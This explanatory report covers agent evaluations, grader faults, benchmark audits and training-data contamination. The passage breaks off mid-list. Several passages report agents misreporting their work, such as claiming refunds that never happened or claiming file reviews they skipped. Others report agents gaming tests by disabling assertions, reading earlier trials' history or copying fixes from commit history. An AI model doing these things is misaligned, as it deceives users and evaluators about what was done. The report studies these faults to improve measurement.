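# How coding agents and conversational agents are evaluated, and where the scores mislead

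## The parts of an agent evaluation

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act over many steps. A coding agent reads files, edits them, runs the program and edits again if there is an error. A customer-service agent talks with a customer, looks up an order and changes the company's records. An agent evaluation tests how well an agent does its work. Someone gives the agent a job under controlled conditions, lets it run and grades the result. Developers use the scores to compare models and decide what to release, and companies use them to decide what to buy.

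*How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts from government, universities and industry found no shared definition of an agent at a workshop in October 2025, and it favors treating agency as a matter of degree. The feedback loop is the important part for grading. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post by Hamin and Edelman from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes agent evaluations as tests of whether models can use tools in a "multi-turn feedback loop", in which each action returns a result that shapes the next action.

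A program can grade a multiple-choice question by comparing the model's one-letter answer with the answer key. Agents are much harder to grade. An agent that looks up the wrong order at step three carries the mistake into every later step, and two agents can take quite different routes and both be right. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for the extra difficulty. The evaluator has to build a working environment and tools, and the agent returns code, file edits or free text that no answer key could list in advance.

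### Tasks, trials and outcomes

The basic vocabulary comes from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in January 2026. A *task* is one test case with a defined starting state and success criteria. A *trial* is one agent's attempt at a task. Agents behave differently from run to run, so evaluators usually run several trials of each task. Every trial has to start from a clean environment. In some of its own evaluations, Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials.

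The *transcript* is the full record of a trial's messages, tool calls and results. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the trial ends. A flight-booking agent may tell the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

An agent's final message often doesn't match what the agent did. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 1,730 failed trials from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. In 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, the agent's last message reported an action that had not happened. The figure was 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. One airline agent told a customer that a $686 refund had gone to their card, but the database had no record of it. Advani sorted the messages by matching phrases, a crude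 method, but human labels agreed with the result in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

An evaluator who looked only at outcomes would also miss whether the agent did work that doesn't change the environment, such as reading files. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to review sets of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 trials, the agent skipped at least one file entirely. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, its final report either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. Only the tool calls in the transcript could show that the agent had skipped files.

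A *grader* is the program, model or person that scores some aspect of a trial, and a trial can have several graders. The *evaluation harness* is the software that runs the tasks, records the trials and applies the graders. The *scaffold* is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools and a working loop. Many authors confusingly call both the evaluation harness and the scaffold a "harness".

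### Why a score belongs to a model and a scaffold together

An agent's score depends on the scaffold as well as the model, though benchmark tables tend to list scores by model name. The scaffold determines which tools the model has, what instructions it receives and when the loop stops. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, found that changing the scaffold moved results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

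The usual size of the effect is less clear. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, examined the public SWE-bench Verified submissions and found that the same model's score varied across scaffolds by a median of 15.6 percentage points, compared with a spread of 8.8 points across the entire top thirty. But different teams made those submissions at different times and with different amounts of effort, so the variation can't all be attributed to the scaffold.

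Controlled comparisons mostly find smaller differences between scaffolds. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three models under three scaffolds on the same 642 coding tasks. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three models. Token use varied more than accuracy. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, compared its own simple scaffolds with the commercial products Claude Code and Codex. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of resampled comparisons, about what chance would produce. With GPT-5, Codex did so in 14.5%.

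An elaborate scaffold may add little to a strong model, but the only way to know for a particular pair is to run it. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well rankings would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of fixed model–scaffold pairs scored 0.935 to 0.994, depending on the benchmark, while rankings of the underlying models across scaffolds scored only 0.148 to 0.841. A company buying a finished agent can therefore rely on a leaderboard's order more safely than a researcher who wants to know which model is better.

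The evaluation harness also affects the score. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six limits on computing resources while keeping the model, scaffold and tasks the same. Success rates rose as the limits loosened.

### Three kinds of grader

| Grader | Examples | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Test suites, static analysis, checks on a database | Fast, cheap and repeatable | Rejects good work that takes an unexpected form |
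| Model | A language model that applies a rubric (a written list of criteria) or compares two outputs | Copes with open-ended work and nuance | Verdicts vary between runs and need checking against people |
| Human | Expert review, crowd ratings | The standard for calibrating the other two | Slow and expensive |

Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, with a language model (an *LLM judge*) where necessary, and sparingly with people, to check the other graders' results. An evaluator can require a pass from every grader, or add up weighted scores and set a passing threshold. The evaluator can also give partial credit, since a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails immediately.

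### Closing a login bypass

Anthropic's guide gives two examples of how graders can be combined. In the coding example, the agent has to fix a login system that accepts an empty password. The example includes five graders to show the range, but most real coding evaluations use only tests and perhaps a rubric.

| Grader | What it checks | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The system rejects an empty password and a missing one | A third way in, such as a password of blank spaces; a "fix" that locks everybody out, unless another test logs in a valid user |
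| Static analysis, which inspects source code without running it | Style, type errors, known insecure patterns | The rule that an empty password must fail, since that rule is particular to this program |
| State check | The security log contains a "blocked" event | A login that goes through anyway after the log entry |
| Tool-call check | The agent read the login code, edited a file and ran the tests | Whether the edit was any good |
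| LLM judge with a rubric | Code quality | A bug inside a tidy, readable fix |

A human reviewer could in principle catch everything in the right-hand column, but an engineer would have to spend time on every trial, and reviewers miss bugs too.

The tool-call check would also wrongly fail an agent that found the faulty line with a search command instead of the file-reading tool. Anthropic considers checks for a fixed sequence of tool calls too rigid for this reason. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), a post by two Google engineers, recommends keeping strict checks for simple tasks with one best solution and grading complex tasks by their results.

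### Refunding an angry customer

In the support example, a frustrated customer wants a refund. The state check tests whether the company's records show a resolved ticket and a processed refund. An agent that issued the refund without confirming who the customer was would pass. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a task that an agent completes by breaking the rules.

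A tool-call check covers part of that gap. Anthropic's version requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, refund no more than 100 and send a confirmation message. It would still pass an agent that refunded 90 to a customer who was owed 40.

The LLM judge checks whether the agent showed empathy, gave a clear explanation and made statements that agree with the refund policy it looked up. It is the only grader in the sketch that considers how the agent treated the customer. But a judge that sees only the conversation can't tell a real refund from the false reports that Advani counted. A human rater with the same transcript can't either, but is probably a better judge of tone.

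There is also a limit of ten turns, which catches agents that delay unnecessarily but would fail a patient agent whose customer needed to vent first. In most such tests, a second language model, the *simulated user*, plays the customer, so none of these graders uses feedback from a real customer.

### Validity, reliability and reward hacking

*Validity* is the degree to which a score measures what people take it to measure. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains, drawing on the literature on educational and psychological testing, that a test is valid only with respect to a particular interpretation of its score. For example, the pass that the agent received on the state check after skipping the identity check is good evidence that the refund went through, but poor evidence that the agent is fit to handle refunds. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026)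 objects that researchers have treated database checks, LLM judges and transcript checks as interchangeable measures of a single "success", although handling the task and respecting the policy are separate.

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. In the refund example, the empathy criterion is the least reliable because an LLM judge may pass a reply in one run and fail the identical reply in the next. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) lists this inconsistency among the drawbacks of LLM judges. The agent's behavior also varies between runs. On fifteen retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) put the noise from running each task once at 0.133, or two tasks in fifteen. Changing the scaffold made a difference of at most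 four tasks, so a single run per task is weak evidence about scaffolds.

High reliability does not make a score valid. Caban (2026) points out in *Measurement Without Validity* that graders can agree perfectly about a conversation that an unrealistic simulated user has distorted.

*Reward hacking* means raising the score by means that do not accomplish the intended task. In the login example, the agent could write a "blocked" event into the security log itself, and the state check would pass with the hole still open. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for high-scoring behavior. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that the problem is acute for agents because they can run code, which gives them many unintended ways to reach a solution. In at least 0.2% of their SWE-bench Verified logs, Hamin and Edelman found that models had disabled the assertions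 in a program so that its tests would pass. NIST argues that what matters for the measurement is that the solution violated the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that it was cheating.

### Flawed tasks and flawed graders

A trial can also get the wrong grade when the agent doesn't cheat, either because the task is flawed and a capable agent cannot pass it, or because the grader is flawed and an incapable agent can pass.

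The login task would be flawed if its tests called a function by a name that wasn't in the instructions. Anthropic describes real cases of this problem. Some Terminal-Bench tasks required a script without specifying where to save it, but the tests passed only if it was in one particular place. In some of METR's tasks, agents were instructed to reach a stated score, but the grading required them to exceed it, so agents that followed the instruction were penalized. On τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off than the expected solution did.

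In the best-known case of a flawed grader, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. Some of those tasks ask for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct result is an unchanged database. On these tasks, the grader gives the same score to an agent that correctly refuses the request and one that returns nothing.

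The two are not always easy to separate, and Zhu and colleagues class the do-nothing result as a problem of task design. CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results, is also hard to classify. Its grading code wrongly penalized capable agents by rejecting answers such as "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, then 95% after researchers fixed the grading, clarified ambiguous instructions, dealt with tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly and switched to a less restrictive scaffold. Because several things changed at once, the 53-point gain can't be attributed to any one of them.

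Dan and colleagues define a valid task as one where every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails, which rules out both faults. They had to repair or retire 480 of the 731 tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro. An easy first check for both faults is that the *reference patch*, the human-written change that originally solved the task, should pass and an empty patch should fail. All 642 tasks in the new version pass this check, but it catches only obvious faults, since a test can accept the reference patch and still reject every other correct solution.

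### New capability and regression

Evaluators also run tasks for two purposes. A capability evaluation measures what an agent can do, and Anthropic advises starting it with tasks that the agent mostly fails, to leave room for improvement. A regression check tests whether the agent still handles everything it used to, so its pass rate should stay close to 100%. A score of 60% would be unremarkable in a capability evaluation, but in a regression check it would mean that something had broken.

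As agents improve, tasks that once measured capability become regression tests. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, solves 99.4% of SWE-Bench Pro V2. Dan and colleagues accept that small differences among the strongest systems on this suite no longer reflect capability, but they recommend it as a regression test because a failure on a task that all recent systems solve deserves investigation.

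Mullen and Gunderman go further and treat catching regressions as the main reason to have an evaluation suite. They consider a 2% gain less important than confidence that a new prompt, tool or model has not made the agent worse. They favor small checks on single behaviors, such as whether the agent asks a question when a request is vague, because a drop in one of these, unlike a drop in an overall score, points to a cause. Because agents vary so much between runs, Mullen and Gunderman track pass rates over large batches and would not block a code change over one failed run.

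## Grading code by running tests

Most coding benchmarks grade an agent by running tests on its code. A test is a short program that calls part of the software with a known input and checks the result. Software projects already have large collections of tests, so anyone who builds a benchmark from a real project gets a grader with little extra work. In principle, tests also accept any fix that makes the program behave correctly, however the agent wrote it. But engineers wrote those tests to check one particular change, not to grade other attempts at the same problem, and most of the faults below come from that mismatch.

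### SWE-bench, step by step

SWE-bench came out in 2023 and uses twelve open-source Python projects from GitHub, a site where programmers publish and discuss code. Its builders collected pull requests (proposed code changes) that resolved a reported issue, changed the project's tests and won the maintainers' approval. Each one becomes a task as follows:

1. The builders roll the project's code back to the version just before the fix.
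2. The agent receives that code and the text of the issue, and nothing else.
3. The agent edits the code, and the evaluation harness saves the edits as a patch.
4. The harness applies the patch, adds the hidden tests from the original pull request and runs two sets of tests. The *fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The *pass-to-pass* tests already pass on the old code and should keep passing, since a fix shouldn't break anything else.
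5. The agent solves the task only if every test in both sets passes.

There is no partial credit. A patch that passes nineteen tests out of twenty gets the same grade as an empty one.

The full set has 2,294 tasks, but most published scores are for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 that OpenAI released in August 2024. Many of the original tasks had vague descriptions or tests that could fail a correct fix (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed sound.

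The tasks in Verified are small. The reviewers expected about 90% of the fixes to take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and only three to take more than four hours, according to Brand and Denain's report for Epoch AI, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025). Nearly half of the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django.

SWE-Bench Pro follows the same procedure with longer tasks from a wider range of projects. Its public part has 731 tasks. The benchmark also gives the agent a list of requirements based on the original fix, to supply details missing from the issue.

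### Terminal-Bench checks the machine

In Terminal-Bench, the agent gets a command line inside a container (a disposable, isolated computing environment) and an instruction, such as to build the Linux kernel from source. It can install programs, write files or change settings. When it stops, tests check the state of the container rather than a patch. People write the tasks by hand and verify a solution for each one.

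This allows for a much wider range of work than bug fixing, including data analysis and network configuration. But anything that affects the machine can also affect the grade. In May 2026 the benchmark's maintainers had to repair 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), nine tasks relied on something online that had since changed, and eight allowed too little time, memory or other resources for at least one valid approach. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests. One task asked for a query in one database language, PostgreSQL, but its tests expected output from another, Spark SQL.

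*Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports that the repairs raised scores by up to 12 percentage points across 19 agents. The order of the agents barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 between the old and new versions (1 would mean an identical order). The faults had made agents in general look weaker than they were, but someone looking only for the best agent would have got nearly the same answer.

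Buchanan and colleagues also found that score differences caused by time limits can be mistaken for differences in ability. Replacing the Codex scaffold with a plainer one, Terminus 2, lowered the same OpenAI model's score by up to 29.9 points. Raising the time limit for each task closed the gap, so the agents using Terminus 2 had mostly been running out of time.

### Correct work that fails

A test suite can make two errors: it can reject a correct solution or accept a wrong one.

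A task from the Python tool pylint shows how the first error happens. Pylint can draw diagrams of a program's classes, and a user filed an issue because the diagrams ignored type hints, which are labels in Python code that state what type a value is, such as text. The engineer who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`. The hidden tests import that function by name, but the issue doesn't mention it. An agent that reads the type hints correctly but gives its function a different name gets an import error before any test in the file can run.

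In one task from sympy, a mathematics library, the agent must fix a function that solves equations of the form *x*ⁿ ≡ *a* (mod *p*) but misses the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is divisible by *p*. The original pull request fixed this issue and two others with the same function, and its tests cover all three, but the agent sees only the text of this one. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

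OpenAI counts these as separate faults ("narrow" tests for pylint, "wide" tests for sympy), but in both cases the tests are too strict because they require something the task never stated.

The missing detail can be tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a SWE-Bench Pro task whose instructions called for one space while the hidden test expected two. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a more extreme case from the same benchmark, in which an agent has to reproduce a bug to pass the hidden tests. The project flipt had an "is not one of" operator that behaved exactly like "is one of", and the tests predate the fix.

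### Wrong work that passes

Low-coverage tests are harder to spot because no one reports a problem when a patch passes. Two 2025 studies looked for them in SWE-bench Verified by comparing agents' patches with the reference patches.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for each task, then ran them on the reference patch and on every agent patch that had passed the original tests. If an agent patch and the reference patch gave different results, two of the researchers checked by hand whether the original tests had been too weak.

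One example comes from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data in its two inputs, *x* and *y*. The original test covers only cases where both inputs have gaps. An IBM agent wrote a patch that removes the gaps from each input separately and raises an error if the resulting lengths differ. The patch passes the original test but fails when only *x* has a gap, which is probably more common in practice.

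Yu and colleagues found tests this weak in 26 (5.2%) of the tasks in Verified. Agents had submitted 584 patches that passed the original tests for those tasks, and 92 of them failed the added tests.

They also found a fault in how the SWE-bench harness reads test results. The harness uses pattern matching to extract test names from a text log. When a Django test printed its description on a separate line, the parser recorded the description instead of the test's name. Errors like this affected the records for 271 of the 500 tasks, though most did not change the grades. The corrected parser exposed 79 wrong patches that SWE-bench had marked as passed.

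After both repairs, 11 of the 45 agents on the Verified leaderboard changed rank, though scores moved very little. Amazon's agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and the agent devlo from 54.2% to 53.6%, leaving them tied for first. The true number of weak tests is probably higher, because the method works only on tasks that at least one agent had solved, and only GPT-4o wrote tests.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran each project's entire test suite on patches from three agents. Of the patches that had passed SWE-bench, 7.8% failed, which lowered the agents' scores by an average of 4.5 points.

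They then used a tool called PatchDiff, in which a language model writes tests meant to pass on one patch and fail on the other. It found a difference in behavior between the agent's patch and the reference patch in 29.6% of cases. A different patch isn't necessarily a wrong one, so the authors inspected 77 of them by hand:

| Verdict | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
| Correct | 4 | 5.2% |
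| Impossible to decide | 51 | 66.2% |

One of the wrong patches concerned sympy's code for points in a plane. Under a certain setting, creating an ordinary point failed with an error saying that it had imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch skipped the check under that setting. Ordinary points then worked, but the library also accepted points that really had imaginary coordinates.

Wang and colleagues estimate from the sample that 11% of all passing patches were wrong and that this inflated the agents' scores by 6.4 points on average (their abstract gives 6.2). The estimate assumes that wrong patches are as common among the uninspected cases as in the sample.

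In one of the 51 undecidable patches, an agent had to make it possible to save a chart to a file. When the chart was reloaded, the agent's patch dropped the chart's link to the drawing window, while the reference patch kept it. The issue didn't say which behavior the user wanted, so a stricter test would fail the agent's patch over a requirement that the task never stated. When an issue is vague, tests strict enough to reject wrong patches can also reject valid ones, so better tests alone can't fix both errors.

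### The 59.4% figure

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because of contamination and an audit of the benchmark's tests. The audit covered 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

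They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, as in the pylint example, and in 18.8% the tests checked for behavior that the description left out, as in the sympy example. Another 5.1% had other faults.

Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated the same benchmark's error rate at only 5–10%. Much of the gap arises because OpenAI audited tasks that a good model struggled with. Those tasks are more likely to be broken, since any model will struggle with a broken task. The 59.4% of audited tasks that OpenAI found faulty amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of all 500 if the unaudited tasks have no such faults.

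That is still more than 10%. Brand and Denain started from 85 tasks that none of the top five agents had solved, checked 40 of them by hand and judged 14 (35%) invalid. They then extrapolated from that result to the rest of the benchmark. OpenAI found a much higher rate in a larger pool of hard tasks, and chance is unlikely to explain all of the difference. The gap is also surprising because Brand and Denain deliberately counted borderline cases as invalid to get an upper bound. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's six engineers per task, who could draw on the failed attempts from 64 runs, noticed unstated requirements that a single reading would miss. 16% is therefore the better estimate for overly strict tests.

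The audit provides little evidence about low-coverage tests because it excluded tasks that o3 solved every time. Some of those tasks could have test suites that accept almost any solution.

If no agent could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which would leave only 2.7 points for improvement. Some agents did pass such tasks, which OpenAI took as a sign that they had seen the answers in training.

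### What 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro can mean

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement but withdrew the recommendation five months later. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken.

In this second audit, an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the whole benchmark and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed twice. In one review, agents investigated each task in its own environment, where they could run the tests and study the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks. In the other, five engineers looked at each task, and they found 249 broken tasks.

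By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. To see what that score can mean, it helps to separate the faults that make a task easier from those that make it harder. Low-coverage tests were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agent review, and 9.4% according to the engineers. In nearly all of the other broken tasks, the agent had to satisfy requirements that the prompt left out or contradicted. The last two rows of this table follow by arithmetic:

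| | Agent review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Mainly low-coverage tests | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Other faults, mostly unstated requirements | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| Highest score for an agent that passes none of those | 76.7% | 75.3% |
| Lowest possible pass rate on the remaining tasks, given a score of 80.3% | 74% | 74% |

An agent that fixed every fairly described issue but couldn't guess unstated details would score about 76%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least 26 tasks whose tests required details missing from the prompt, and perhaps many more if it failed some of the fairly described ones.

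An agent can pass a task that reviewers called broken without having seen the answer. An overly strict test accepts only one form of the solution, and an agent that follows the project's conventions will sometimes write that form. The reviewers may also have called some tasks broken that a careful reader of the code could solve. But an agent could also have seen the original fix in training or, as The Decoder reports of some models, copied it from the project's commit history.

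A score of 80.3% could mean that the model solved all of the fair tasks and about a fifth of the unfair ones, that it solved all of the unfair tasks and only 74% of the fair ones, or anything in between. A rise of a few points from one model to the next could also come from either kind of task. The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% is too large to come from the unfair tasks alone, so the models certainly improved.

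The share of lenient tests is probably too low in both columns, because OpenAI's filter drew heavily on failed attempts and a lenient test doesn't produce failures. Claude examined 100 random tasks for *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, and lenient tests were one of the most common problems it found. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. The author suspects that the benchmark's builders collected any code change that touched a test file, even if it only updated old tests to keep them running.

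There is no agreed rate of broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, because the rate depends on how serious a fault must be to count. Dan and colleagues changed or dropped 480 tasks for their new version, about twice as many as OpenAI called broken.

### Rigid answer matching in CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench grades numerical answers instead of code. The agent gets the code and data behind a scientific paper, has to get the code running, and answers questions about the results. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the benchmark's developers, reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 78% when they replaced their own scaffold with Claude Code, and to 95% after they regraded eight tasks and dropped one. About two-thirds of the 53-point gain came from the scaffold and one-third from the grading changes.

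Claude Code didn't help every model. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, the older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% with the developers' scaffold and 42% with Claude Code.

The grading fault came from a rule meant to be lenient. Scientific code often gives slightly different results from run to run, so the developers ran each task three times by hand and calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall. The grader accepted any answer in that range. But when a program gave exactly the same number all three times, the interval shrank to a single point, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding.

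Other tasks had ambiguous questions, and Opus 4.5 often reached a correct answer by a method the developers hadn't expected. They dropped one task, which needed a dataset from a web address that no longer worked.

The grading faults weren't obvious when the benchmark was built, because the best agent solved only about 20% of it. Weak agents fail through their own mistakes before a faulty grader can affect the result. As agents improve, they make fewer mistakes, so the grader's faults cause a growing share of the remaining failures. This also helps explain why audits of SWE-bench Verified kept finding new problems after three engineers had approved every task.

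### Checking and repairing the tests

The simplest safeguard is to run the tests on a reference solution. If a known good answer fails, something is wrong with the task. This check misses the flaw in the pylint task, because the reference patch contains the function that the tests import. Anthropic sets a higher standard, under which two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passes. It also suggests that if a frontier model fails a task in all of 100 trials, the task is more likely to be broken than hard. Results on Terminal-Bench support this, since after the repairs in version 2.1, no task remained that every agent failed.

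Running a project's full test suite is also cheap, and it catches patches that break distant parts of the program. But a failed test doesn't always mean the fix is wrong, because some tests check for things like stray spaces at the end of a line. Newly written tests catch more wrong patches. In the PatchDiff sample, half of the 22 wrong patches passed every test the developers had written. UTBoost's tests cost about $1.60 per task, and the authors also spent time checking them.

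But every added test may reject correct work. Brand and Denain warn that tests which only the reference patch can pass would make a task harder or even impossible. Whoever adds tests therefore has to add any missing details to the instructions. SWE-Bench Pro's lists of requirements were meant to supply such details, but according to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, they often specify too much, including details of the original fix that no test checks.

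Language models can now do much of the auditing. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) presents BenchGuard, a system in which models look for contradictions between a task's instructions, reference solution and grading code. It found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's authors confirmed, including some that made tasks unsolvable. An audit of 50 bioinformatics tasks cost less than $15.

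*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used a similar system to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The system reported major faults in 25.7% of all tasks and 14.1% of the coding tasks. It also flagged the pylint and sympy tasks without access to OpenAI's post.

The best test of an automated audit is whether it finds faults that people have found independently. Terminal-Bench's maintainers had fixed 21 distinct faults in their instructions, tests and environments, and the audit found 14 of them, or 17 with partial matches. Of its 24 findings on the benchmark, 14 matched a fix exactly, and some of the others were real faults that the maintainers had missed. On BixBench, another benchmark, only half of the findings matched a known fault. Maintainers could reasonably use an audit's findings to decide where to look, but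 they shouldn't delete tasks based on those findings alone.

The same study found that removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The rise is consistent with the flagged tasks having overly strict tests but doesn't show that they did, because removing any set of tasks that agents tend to fail raises the average, even if those tasks are merely hard.

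OpenAI concluded from its two audits that old pull requests make poor test material, and it called for benchmarks that experienced developers write for the purpose. These would end the mismatch between an issue and tests written for a different reason, but they could still have other faults. People wrote the Terminal-Bench tasks by hand, with verified solutions, and 31% of the tasks still needed repair.

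The Terminal-Bench maintainers have since started to treat the benchmark as software that needs regular updates. Terminal-Bench 4.0 fixed 19 tasks, removed eight and gave every task a time limit of eight hours, which frontier models rarely reach. When the first digit of the version number changes, users have to rerun the agents. When the second changes, they only have to regrade the saved trials, and when the third changes, old scores still stand. The drawback is that scores from different major versions aren't comparable. For example, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) page lists a top score of 87.64% on October 1, which can't be compared with a result from version 4.0.

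### Publishing the audit with the score

A reader of a leaderboard usually can't tell whether anyone has done any of this. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, an article that *Communications of the ACM* has accepted, proposes a simple rule: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a score would also have to publish:

- how people reviewed the tasks, and what they removed
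- which details the tests require without stating them
- what the builders did to keep the answers out of training data
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

Ganhotra wants the same for the private benchmarks that AI companies quote in their announcements, which nobody outside the company can check at all.

OpenAI's audits would not meet this standard, because OpenAI published its findings but not its verdicts on individual tasks. Without a list of the broken tasks, we can tell only that the model that scored 80.3% passed between 74% and 100% of the sound ones. Anyone with that list and the model's results could work out the exact rate in minutes. The proposal is practical, since Wang, Bianchi and colleagues released their findings for every task and the Terminal-Bench maintainers discuss each repair in public.

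One item on Ganhotra's list could backfire. A public document listing the function names that hidden tests import may end up in the training data of the next models, which would then pass those tests because they had seen the names. Publishing only the IDs of the faulty tasks would mostly avoid this and would be enough to calculate the second score.

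## Benchmark answers in the training data

Language models learn from huge collections of public text and code, which contain the answers to many coding benchmarks. *Contamination* is a model's exposure, during training, to the tasks or answers later used to test it. It can raise a score even when the agent does nothing improper during the trial. For example, an agent may give a new function the exact name that the hidden tests require because the model was trained on the answer.

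### How the answers get in

SWE-bench takes its tasks from popular open-source projects, and model developers want to train on the same projects. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training, contains more than 85% of the source projects of six bug-fixing benchmarks.

Developers also prefer recent copies of each project for training, because a model trained on old code tends to call functions that no longer exist. The benchmark uses each project as it was just before the fix, but the training copy usually dates from after the fix. More than half of the fixes in the six benchmarks were still present in later versions of the code. A model can therefore learn the answer from ordinary code that isn't labeled as an answer.

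Release notes also reveal answers, since they announce new features and often name them. Sometimes the benchmark's own files get into the training data. For *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base a problem from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and let the model keep writing after its answer. It wrote the next four problems in order, with their reference solutions and the original's misspelling "examble". Across many such runs, it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval.

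### Why a hint is enough

Remembering even a small part of a solution can help an agent pass, because strict tests often require details that the task never states. In one Django task, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django's release notes list it under version 4.1. The model still had to write the feature itself, so its patch need not resemble the reference patch, but it already had the parameter name that the tests required.

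GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which account for 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark. That figure doesn't measure contamination, because the model may have passed some of these tasks by following the project's conventions, and exposure to the answers may also have helped it on fair tasks.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, shows something similar on Terminal-Bench 4.0. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The hidden tests check the range of each voice, but the instructions don't give the ranges. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that when the model was asked to list its instructions, it listed all four ranges.

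A trained musician could guess roughly what those ranges are, so one example doesn't prove much. The comparison with the older Kimi K3 is more convincing. When the models solved tasks normally, K3.1 Pro's output included hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks and K3's on only one, according to an LLM judge. An earlier report by Schaeffer and Räuker, which this study replicated, found that K3.1 kept applying such a rule after they edited the task to contradict it. A model inferring the rule from the instructions would have changed its answer.

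### Questioning three models

To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI built an automated probe and ran it on every task in SWE-bench Verified:

1. GPT-5 receives the task's ID, description, reference patch and tests.
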